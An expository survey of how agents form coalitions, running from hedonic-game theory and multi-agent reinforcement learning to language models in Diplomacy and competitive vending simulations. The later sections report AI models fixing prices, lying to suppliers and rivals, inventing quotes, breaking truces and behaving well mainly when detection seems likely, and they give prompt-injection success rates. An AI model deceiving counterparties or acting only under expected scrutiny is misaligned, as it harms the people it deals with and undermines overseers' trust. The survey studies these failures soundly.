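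Suppose A likes only B, B likes only C, and C likes only A, and each counts the remaining agent as an enemy. Whether they form a group depends on how they weigh friends against enemies. Dimitrov, Borm and colleagues (2006), in *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games*, studied two rules. An agent that seeks friends first prefers whichever group has more of its friends, and considers enemies only to break ties. An agent that avoids enemies first prefers whichever group has fewer of its enemies, and considers friends only to break ties. With three agents, the first rule amounts to scoring 3 for each friend and −1 for each enemy, and the second to scoring 1 and −3.

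| Group | Score if friends come first | Score if enemies come first |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent alone | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | A: 3, B: −1 | A: 1, B: −3 |
| A, B and C | 2 each | −2 each |

If the agents care more about having friends in their group than about avoiding enemies, all three form one stable group. A would rather be alone with B, but B refuses because it would lose its only friend. If avoiding enemies matters more, all three stay alone, because any larger group would put at least one agent with an enemy. The likes and dislikes are the same in both cases, so a designer who specifies only who likes whom hasn't determined which groups will form.

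An enemy in this theory is an agent to avoid. This differs from the hostility that the weight *a* measures, because an agent can avoid another without wanting to lower the other's payoff.

Dimitrov and colleagues proved that a stable partition always exists under either rule. When friends come first, we can find one by drawing an arrow from each agent to each of its friends and grouping agents that can reach one another by following arrows. In the example the arrows form a circle, so all three agents belong in one group. A breakaway set with members from several groups would fail because at least one member would be worse off and refuse to join. Arrows between groups never form a loop, so at least one of the groups involved has no arrows to the others, and its members have no friends among the agents from those groups. If all of its members join the breakaway set, they gain only enemies.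 If only some join, at least one of them loses a friend who stays behind.

When agents put avoiding enemies first, only mutual friends can share a group. The largest set of agents who all like one another forms a group, then the largest such set among the rest, and so on. The arrow method is fast even for huge populations, but finding the largest set of mutual friends is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

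Checking whether a partition is stable can be harder than finding a stable one. In *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals*, Chen, Csáji and colleagues (2022) proved that even when agents put friends first, no fast method can tell whether a given partition is stable, unless P = NP. They point out that this may protect existing groups, since members can't easily work out whether they would prefer a breakaway group. The protection is weak when groups are small, because checking is then feasible.

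The guarantee of a stable partition also depends on agents having such simple preferences. *Core Stability in Hedonic Games among Friends and Enemies* (2017) shows that a stable partition may not exist when agents put avoiding enemies first and are neutral towards some others. Woeginger gives an example with three agents. A would most like to pair with B and next with C, B prefers C and then A, and C prefers A and then B. All of them would rather be alone than in a group of three. Any pair then breaks up, because one of its members would rather be with the agent left out, who would rather be in a pair than alone.

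Even when stable partitions exist, agents who leave whenever they see a better option may never reach one. In another of Woeginger's examples, four agents each pair up with one of four others. If two agents prefer each other to their current partners, they pair up, and so do the partners they left. Five of the 24 possible pairings are stable, but this process can cycle forever from 16 of the others.

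### Goodwill that stops at the edge of the group

Agents may also care how happy their friends are. *Altruistic Hedonic Games* (Nguyen, Rey and colleagues, 2016) adds this to the friends-first rule, with three degrees of altruism. A selfish-first agent uses its friends' scores only to break ties. An equal-treatment agent averages its own score with theirs. A truly altruistic agent decides by its friends' average score and uses its own only to break ties.

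The difference shows in an example with five agents, so a friend now scores 5 and an enemy −1. Agent 1 is friends with 2 and 3. Agent 2 is also friends with 5, and agent 3 with 4.

| Group | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score | Agent 3's score | Average of 1's friends in the group | Average including agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| All five | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
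| 1, 2, 5 | 4 | 10 | not in group | 10 | 7 |

If agent 1 is selfish-first, it wants to be with its two friends. Under equal treatment, it wants everyone together. If it is truly altruistic, its favourite groups are 1, 2 and 5 or, equally, 1, 3 and 4, and in either case it leaves out one of its two friends to please the other.

This happens because agent 1 counts only the friends in its own group, so a friend it leaves behind drops out of the average. *Altruism in Coalition Formation Games* (Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe, 2023) calls this a major disadvantage and proposes counting friends in other groups too. In the example, agent 3 would score 5 if it stayed with agent 4, and the average for agent 1's friends would be 7.5. They average 8 when all five agents are together, so agent 1 would no longer prefer to leave.

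*Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (Rothe and Schlotter, 2025) gives a harsher example, in which each agent rates a group by the lowest score among itself and its friends in that group. Four of the five agents leave the fifth, even though one of them is its only friend. In the full group, the fifth agent scores 2 because three of the others are its enemies, so its friend also rates the group at 2. Without the fifth agent, the friend rates the group at 9. A designer who wants an agent to care about its friends therefore has to make sure the agent can't satisfy this goal by expelling the unhappy ones.

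Altruism also makes stability harder to guarantee. *A Simulator for Hedonic Games* (2017) reports a proof that selfish-first agents always have a stable partition, but lists the question as open for the other two degrees of altruism.

### Agents that have to learn who their friends are

Agents in hedonic games know from the start who their friends are, and they never have to do anything together. Bowen Baker of OpenAI trained agents that had to work out who their friends were and then cooperate with them (*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, 2020).

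In each training episode, agent *i* received

*T*ᵢ₁ × reward of agent 1 + *T*ᵢ₂ × reward of agent 2 + …

The numbers *T* form a matrix with one row per agent. At the start of the episode, the program divided the agents into random groups. It then drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each pair within a group and for each agent's own reward, and scaled each row to add up to 1. Agents in different groups put no weight on each other's rewards. For example, if an agent drew 0.8 for itself and 0.4 for its only partner, its row became 2/3 and 1/3, which is the same attitude as *a* = 1/2.

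Each agent saw its own noisy copy of the true matrix, along with how unreliable each number was, and some agents got better information than others. An agent that couldn't tell whether another was a friend had to judge by what the other did. In most tests, Baker told all the agents, accurately, that each would receive only its own reward, so any cooperation in those tests came from what they had learned in training.

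The simplest test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2. Agents trained only on their own reward always defected. Baker's agents cooperated with copies of themselves. They defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

The uneven information mattered. When both agents saw the same noisy numbers in training, they learned to always defect. When they saw different noisy numbers but were equally uncertain, they cooperated, though often with the constant defector too. If teammates shared rewards almost equally and knew it for certain, they never learned to reciprocate. An agent that already knows who its friends are has little reason to watch what they do. Weis and colleagues' agents also needed this uncertainty to cooperate.

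Baker tested for reputation with three agents, two of which played at each step while the third watched. In one test, an agent watched a fixed program play until the last step, then played against it. The agent usually defected if the program had been defecting and cooperated if it had been cooperating. Agents that had trained without uncertainty never learned to do this. In a harder test, an agent had to remember a good partner while that partner played an opponent that always defected. The agent then cooperated more with the partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but its behavior was far from perfect.

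Baker's agents formed teams in a game called Prisoner's Buddy. In each round, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. If Alice leaves Bob for Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 2 from the new pair and 1 from Bob's choice, so an agent can gain from betrayal for a round. Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing. Baker's agents split into pairs, which usually lasted for the whole episode. Before each scored round, they had four unscored steps of choosing, which they could use to settle who would pair with whom.

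In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents can attack one another and need food, but there is enough for only two. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it survives. It loses 100 when it dies and is then out for 100 steps. Baker's agents died less often than selfish learners and earned a higher average reward. Deaths were spread fairly evenly among the selfish learners, but up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent among Baker's. Baker takes this as a sign that two agents had formed a coalition and mostly kept the third from the food, though the death counts don't show directly that the two helped each other. Agents trained in fixed teams of two and one did better than Baker's agents.

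In Oasis, two agents learned to cooperate and leave the third to starve, even though training never gave any of these agents a negative weight on another's reward. Baker later tried negative weights and found that they made reputation emerge much more reliably, but reported no figures. Training with hostile partners may help teach an agent whom to trust.

### Why selfish learners fail to ally

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies agents with no shared rewards, in games where the players' total payoff is fixed. With three players, two can still gain at the third's expense. Forming that alliance can be a social dilemma, because each ally may do better by letting the other make the sacrifices.

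Such "alliance dilemmas" are common. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions each. In 54% of them, some fixed behaviour by one player put the other two in a social dilemma, under a definition that also includes stag hunts.

The main experiment used a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. If everyone throws their chips away, each gets 1/3. If two players swap chips, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. But a player that gives a chip and gets none back helps a rival, who can then win outright.

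Selfish learners quickly learned to throw everything away and couldn't establish reciprocity on their own. But when the experimenters replaced one of them with a program that copied another player's gifts, that other player learned to swap gifts with the program.

The experimenters then let agents sign contracts. At each step, an agent could name a partner, an action it would take and an action it wanted in return. If two offers matched, the game forced both agents to comply. Two agents that could sign contracts learned to swap chips and shut out a third that couldn't. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair, and the agents that signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

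In a version closer to human contracts, agents could break their promises. An agent that signed a contract lost 1 point if it didn't do what it had promised within six steps. Early in training, agents acted almost at random and broke so many contracts that they would have learned never to sign any. Hughes and colleagues therefore made agents offer randomly chosen contracts some of the time. The agents first learned to sign agreements not to give each other anything, and only later agreed to swap. They gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts, probably because they sometimes broke their promises.

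Baker's pairs in Prisoner's Buddy cooperated without contracts, but their training had included shared rewards. The agents in Gifting never shared rewards, and to cooperate they needed an outside authority to enforce contracts and some forced practice in using them.

### Promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each try to own most of the supply centres on a map of Europe. Players can support one another's armies, so they gain by planning moves together, but the rules let them break any promise. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) used the game to study agreements in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. They took agents that already played well without communicating and gave them ways to negotiate in pairs.

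In one version, two agents could agree only to leave each other in peace, and in another they could agree on exact moves for the next turn. To choose a deal, an agent simulated what might happen under many possible deals and looked for one close to the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. When the agents had to keep their agreements, those that negotiated exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate, and those that could only agree to peace won up to 1.56 times as often.

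The honest negotiators lost their advantage once agents could break agreements. An agent that accepted deals and then played whatever suited it best, assuming its partners would keep their word, won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One was to refuse any further deals with an agent that had broken a promise. The stronger one was to punish it for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised

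own chance of winning − α × the deserter's chance of winning,

with α set to 1. That is a weight of *a* = −1, which a broken promise switches on. By the definition Macé and colleagues use, these agents are spiteful, because they harm a deserter even when doing so no longer deters anyone. When most players were of this kind, deserters won less often than they did.

The experimenters then tuned a deserter to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It learned to wait until betrayal would gain it a lot and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements. In the peace version, games in which it broke an agreement lasted 101 turns on average, and it did so around turn 82. It won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents, or 1.0% more often when agents agreed on exact moves.

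Conditional hostility therefore kept the coalition's members honest for most of the game. It also disadvantaged the agents that practised it, especially when they had many deserters to punish. Kramár and colleagues found that sanctioning agents would have some incentive to stop sanctioning if they could keep learning, so the arrangement was only nearly stable.

Building honesty into the agent instead has had mixed results. Meta trained Cicero, a Diplomacy system that negotiates in ordinary language and beats human experts, to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. But *AI Deception* (2023) found game transcripts in which Cicero broke its agreements and planned deception. Matching messages to current plans doesn't stop an agent from changing its plans later. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Cicero's wins came more from strategy than from the alliance-building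 that distinguishes top human players.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) reports that general language models can also play the full game of Diplomacy without special training, and that larger ones do best. In Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), the most successful models lied to and betrayed other players. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, so these results don't show that the models were hostile in the sense of wanting others to lose.

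### Recognising members and dividing the gains

A coalition can reward loyalty and punish desertion only if its members can tell one another apart. This was easy in the experiments, because Baker's agents could see an identity code for each agent when they tracked reputations, and Diplomacy players always see who moved where. Outside experiments, agents may have only a label to identify one another, and a false label can mislead them, as it did Claude in the procurement task. Programs that can read each other's code avoid this problem, but most agents can't.

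Agents can also lie about whom they like. Flammini, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025) studied this in *Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences*, where a central program sorts agents into groups based on what they report. If agents care more about being with friends than avoiding enemies, a program can always find the best partition without giving anyone an obvious way to gain by lying, though computing that partition is NP-hard. If they care more about avoiding enemies, no program can always find the best partition without creating an obvious way to gain by lying.

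Once the members of a coalition have found one another, they have to divide what they win. Suppose any two of three agents can take a prize of 1 and split it as they like. No split is stable among selfish agents. If A and B take 1/2 each, C can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4, which leaves A and C better off. B can then make a counteroffer, and so on. This problem doesn't arise in Gifting because its rules make the winners share equally.

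Built-in goodwill does help hold a coalition together. Suppose A and B each put a weight *a* on the other's share and no weight on C's. An equal split with B is worth (1 + *a*)/2 to A, so C has to offer A more than that to break the coalition. At *a* = 1/2, C must offer more than 3/4, and at *a* = 1 even the whole prize isn't enough. With full goodwill towards each other, A and B therefore form a coalition that no outside offer can break, and C gets nothing.

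### Whether a shared enemy can replace goodwill

Two agents that dislike the same third agent may side with each other without any goodwill between them. When three agents compete for a fixed total of 1, we can work out how far this goes. Suppose an agent puts a weight of −*h* on the enemy. The enemy gets whatever the other two don't, so

own payoff − *h* × enemy's payoff = (1 + *h*) × [own payoff + *h*/(1 + *h*) × partner's payoff] − *h*.

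Multiplying by 1 + *h* and subtracting *h* doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes. Hostility to the enemy with a weight of −*h* is therefore equivalent to goodwill towards the partner with a weight of *h*/(1 + *h*). For example, −1 on the enemy is equivalent to +1/2 on the partner. No amount of hostility is equivalent to +1, so C could always tempt A away with a large enough share of the prize.

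Sharing an opponent is not enough to make agents form a coalition. Hughes and colleagues show this with a game called Matching, in which three players each choose one of two actions. If one player's choice differs from the other two's, it gets nothing and they get 1/2 each. If all three match, each gets 1/3. One stubborn player always repeats the same action, so the other two could leave it with nothing by both choosing the opposite. Selfish learners instead ended up copying the stubborn player and got 1/3 each. A selfish agent never gains by joining the alliance and may lose, because it gets 1/2 whatever it does if its partner chooses the opposite action, but if its partner copies the stubborn player, it gets 1/3 by copying too and nothing by choosing the opposite.

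An attitude changes this. With a weight *a* on its partner, an agent does better to oppose the stubborn player if it expects its partner to do so with a probability above

(2 − *a*)/(2 + 2*a*).

For a selfish agent the threshold is 1, so it never prefers the alliance. The threshold falls to 1/2 when *a* = 1/2 or when the agent puts a weight of −1 on the stubborn player. Two learners that begin by choosing at random would start exactly at that threshold, and stronger goodwill or hostility should lead them to ally. This is a prediction, because Hughes and colleagues didn't train agents with such attitudes.

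Shared hostility towards an enemy can substitute for goodwill between allies only while the enemy's payoff can still change. After that, the hostility no longer affects any choice, and the former allies are indifferent to each other, whereas goodwill would still affect how they treat each other.

What allies do after eliminating a rival depends on what is left to compete for. In Oasis there is enough food for two, so if the third agent never came back, the survivors would have little reason to fight. Baker's version didn't test this, because the dead agent always returned. In Diplomacy only one player can own most of the supply centres, so former allies become each other's main obstacle. The tuned deserter kept its promises for most of the game and broke them when the remaining players were too weak to punish it.

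## Training language models with and against one another

The learners in the experiments described so far started with random policies. A language model starts with habits from human text, and its developer has usually also trained it to be helpful and honest. It can make a promise, suspect a trick or refuse a request before it has played any games with another agent. Training it with other agents therefore changes an existing character, and the outcome depends on which habits the rewards reinforce.

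A model's existing behaviour can also hinder training, because reinforcement learning only strengthens actions the model already takes. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) put a small model, Qwen3-4B, into Cleanup, the game in which some agents must clean a river so that apples can grow. The model fired its cleaning beam on 95.8% of its moves, even when it faced away from the dirt or could see none, and it never turned around. Reinforcement learning raised that share to 98.4%. A network that started with random moves would have turned towards the dirt occasionally, and training could have reinforced those turns.

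### Selfish rewards wear down cooperative habits

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, asked whether a language model's human-like norms protect it from the mutual defection that small selfish learners fall into. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, with each model playing against itself and each side rewarded with its own payoff. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They removed its name and labelled its moves A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall it from their training data.

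Every model ended up greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all started with scores above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the two more complicated games, the Qwen models briefly did better before their scores fell, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and became greedy right away.

The most complicated game, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk before they divide ten coins in each round. Each player is privately dealt rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to what they requested.

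Two players that always ask for everything get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they reveal their hands truthfully and leave all the coins to the player who values them more, the average is 50. The greedy models told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' payoffs, which gives each model a weight of +1 on the other's payoff. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split, including for a third method, Advantage Alignment.

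| First model trained on | Second model trained on | First model's payoff | Second model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of payoffs | Sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of payoffs | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 |

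Two models with full goodwill did almost perfectly together, but one paired with a selfish model did very badly. Advantage Alignment lost some of the gains from cooperation but protected against greedy partners.

The method is a form of opponent shaping that is cheap enough for large models. To train a model, the experimenters play many games from the same starting conditions and compare each result with the others. An agent's advantage, *A*₁, is how much better it did after a given move than in the comparable games, and *A*₂ is the same for the other agent. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to *A*₁. Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

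*A*₁ + *w* × *A*₂,

where *w* is a positive constant times the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages in that game, with recent ones counting more.

So *w* acts like the weight *a*, except that its sign depends on how the game has gone. The agent learns to help the other player after doing well and to hurt it after doing badly. Suppose the other player has just exploited the agent, and *w* is −2. A retaliation that leaves both players 1 point below their usual scores gets −1 + (−2) × (−1) = 1, so training reinforces it even though it lowers the agent's own score. The calculation uses both players' rewards during training, but the finished model has no more information about the game than any other player.

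In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained this way learned something close to tit for tat and averaged 2.96 a round with each other. Models trained without the added term averaged 1.0. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate also led to something like tit for tat in that game, but not to robust cooperation in the other two. Prompting seems to be enough when reciprocating means copying a move, but not when the model has to judge what counts as a fair request.

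A trained model can also learn to exploit one that never trained on the game. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began taking more and more of the coins, sometimes by lying about the rules. Holding scissors against GPT-OSS-120B's rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. When the researchers instead trained a selfish model against a fixed Advantage Alignment model, the selfish model learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more.

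The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs still ended with greedy play. When the experimenters applied the same settings to Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. The results also cover only two-player games.

### High reward without cooperation

Rewarding every agent for the team's success removes the incentive to be greedy, but it doesn't ensure the agents help one another. Mao and Perrault's main experiments show this with models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters. To avoid the problem of the endlessly firing beam, Mao and Perrault gave each model a menu of sensible actions, such as picking up an onion or cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and left the individual steps to an ordinary program. All agents received the team's total reward. They shared one base model, but each had its own small set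 of added weights so they could learn to behave differently.

In one version of the Overcooked kitchen game, two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each can make soup alone. Training raised the pair's output from 0.2 to 6.8 soups per episode, but one cook did nearly all the work. The other chose to wait 72% of the time, and they never handed anything to each other. Judged by the reward curve alone, the training looked like a success for teamwork.

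A second kitchen had the ingredients on one side and the pots on the other, so neither cook could make soup alone. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups. When the experimenters removed one cook, the other delivered none, whereas each cook from the first kitchen could still deliver soup by itself. The agents learned to cooperate when the task required it. When one agent could handle the task alone, the second could idle without losing any of the shared reward.

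The team's score can also understate cooperation. In Harvest, where a patch of apples never recovers once it is picked bare, the untrained model destroyed all six patches by about step 200. The trained team kept two or three alive until the end, at step 400, with about two agents harvesting while the rest waited. Its score rose from about 77 apples to 98. Mao and Perrault call this reward nearly flat, which downplays a 28% rise, but no one could have told from the score alone that the team had stopped destroying its food supply.

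The agents needed separate weights to do well in Cleanup. With them, the team collected about 93 apples, and in the one training run that Mao and Perrault examined closely, three agents specialised in eating, three in cleaning, and one barely moved. When all seven agents shared the same added weights, they collected almost nothing, because every agent learned the same mixture of behaviour and the team couldn't sustain both jobs. Developers who plan to run a team of identical copies may therefore not be able to rely on training to sort out the roles.

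A team's final result may also provide too little information to teach social skills at all. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) trained models on games in which players have hidden roles and must work out whom to vote against. Rewards based only on wins and losses didn't reliably make the models better at this. They improved when they trained alongside teammates and received signals about how well they read and influenced other players.

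### Competing for an audience

Competition between models may harm people who aren't competing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different personalities, who said which message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model only on the winning message. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

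The model's instructions were to remain truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages against the original description, biography or article. The table shows results for text feedback. The win rate is against the untrained model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem checked for | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
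| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, the largest of which is a 189% rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media. In absolute terms, that is about three more false posts in every hundred. Some of the falsehoods were small but specific. One sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, a detail not in the product description, and one post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of 78.

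People also preferred the trained model's writing, at least in sales. They chose the pitches Llama wrote after training over those it wrote before in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated readers' figure.

Winning and lying are less closely linked than the title of El and Zou's paper suggests. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often even though its pitches sold hardly any better, while Llama posted less disinformation on social media even as its posts became more popular. El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones, so their figures don't separate the effect of competition from the effect of fine-tuning on any set of lively messages. The basic mechanism is still plausible, because the reward depended only on which message readers preferred, not on whether it was true.

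A message gained from harming its rival only by taking the rival's readers. The weight *a* on a competitor's payoff therefore doesn't capture the main danger here, which is that the audience's payoff has a weight of zero.

### The training Anthropic removed from Claude

The best-documented case in a commercial model involves a simulated vending machine. In Vending-Bench 2, made by the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. Its score is its final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that some suppliers are adversarial.

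In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. This threat makes the agents compete partly for rank and not only for profit, so each has a reason to want its rivals to do badly.

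According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did well by forming price cartels, lying about paying refunds, and using their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published with the model in May, traces part of this to training. Opus 4.7 had trained on material that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. The aim was to make the model hard for others to cheat, but Anthropic found that the training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed the material for Opus 4.8.

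The change came with worse business performance. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supposed membership. Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 finished behind both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It charged far more than its competitors for a Coke and did not lower the price when sales stopped.

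It is hard to say how much of the lost income came from the removed training. With the reasoning setting at its maximum, Opus 4.7 ended the solo test with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. The gap was much smaller at the lower "high" setting, where they ended with $7,971 and $5,787. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of earlier events more often and probably forgot more. The removed training better explains the bargaining and the scams, which Anthropic gives as the reasons for the weaker results.

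Opus 4.8 was also easier than Opus 4.7 to hijack with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. In Anthropic's coding tests, without extra safeguards, 7.0% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 2.3% against Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 did better in the browser tests, but those used attacks that Anthropic had collected by targeting Opus 4.7. Training against adversarial agents could plausibly help models resist prompt injections, but these tests don't establish that removing that training caused the difference.

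### Whether the misconduct disappeared

Sources give conflicting accounts of Opus 4.8's conduct. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation writes that earlier Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds, and that this misconduct disappeared once Anthropic removed the training. Anthropic's system card likewise says that Opus 4.8 did not show the same misaligned behaviours as Opus 4.7.

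Andon Labs' own post supports this for lying and refunds, but not for cartels and threats. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run, it agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they abandoned the agreed prices.

When Opus 4.8 did turn down a cartel, it usually cited the risk of breaking the rules or being punished in its written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, more often cited ethics. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, as the procurement test of Claude showed. But if fear of detection restrained Opus 4.8, its good behaviour may depend on whether it expects anyone to check. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 increasingly speculated during training about how graders would assess its work, but that this had only modest effects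 on its behaviour.

Some of the earlier conduct returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it lied to a supplier, claiming that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so it could control the competitor's prices. In five Arena runs with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 proposed every cartel that formed. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

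In one run, Fable 5 dismissed price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered it under the name of market stabilisation. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm the act would do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same underlying weights, rates Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in overall behaviour. This is consistent with Andon Labs' findings, because a model can behave as well as its predecessor across a broad set of tests and worse in one competitive market.

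Claude Opus 5 entered the Arena in July 2026 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, citing Andon Labs' findings, reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It also proposed or joined price-fixing schemes after recognising at one point that such a scheme could violate American antitrust law. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Over six Arena runs, it refunded its customers a total of $8.54. TechFeed contrasts this behaviour with Anthropic's statement days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

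| Model | Final balance, solo test | Arena result | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Behind GPT-5.5, ahead of Opus 4.8 | Cartels, lies about refunds, pressure on a competitor |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 (maximum), $5,787 (high) | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Cartels, threats of price wars |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Proposed cartels, lied to a supplier |
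| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Behind GPT-5.6 Sol, ahead of Kimi K3 | Invented quotes, cartels, broken truces, few refunds |

The cartels don't suggest much goodwill among their members. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for at least $2.15 and then immediately charged $2.14. Each bottle cost the seller $1.50, so undercutting the others reduced its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64. Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option, so if three sellers had been sharing them equally, the one-cent cut could have nearly tripled the cheater's sales. The price agreement is a social dilemma for its members, and the simulated customers are better off when it fails.

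### What a comparison between two models can prove

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may differ in many ways besides the removed training, so comparing them can't by itself prove that this training caused the misconduct. Anthropic says it investigates how individual training environments affect alignment, so its conclusion may rest on stronger evidence than the vending results. A clean test would train two copies of one model that differ only in the disputed component, and run both many times against the same opponents.

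The Arena's opponents also changed from one round to the next. Opus 4.8 joined cartels that Fable 5 proposed, which it couldn't have done if no model had proposed one. Small learners given the same reward likewise learned different policies with different partners. Opus 5's 11 broken truces came in games against two models that the earlier Claude models hadn't faced, so they don't show that Opus 4.7 would have been more trustworthy against the same opponents.

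Small samples add to the uncertainty. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap as large as 9 to 4 in twelve runs each would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Email volume doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because the share of Fable 5's emails that tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

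The meaning of Fable 5's relapse depends on how the model was trained. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest. If Fable 5 received such training, its conduct suggests that it is hard to teach those skills without also producing misconduct. If it didn't, then something else can produce the same misconduct, and removing one component could not have been enough to prevent it.

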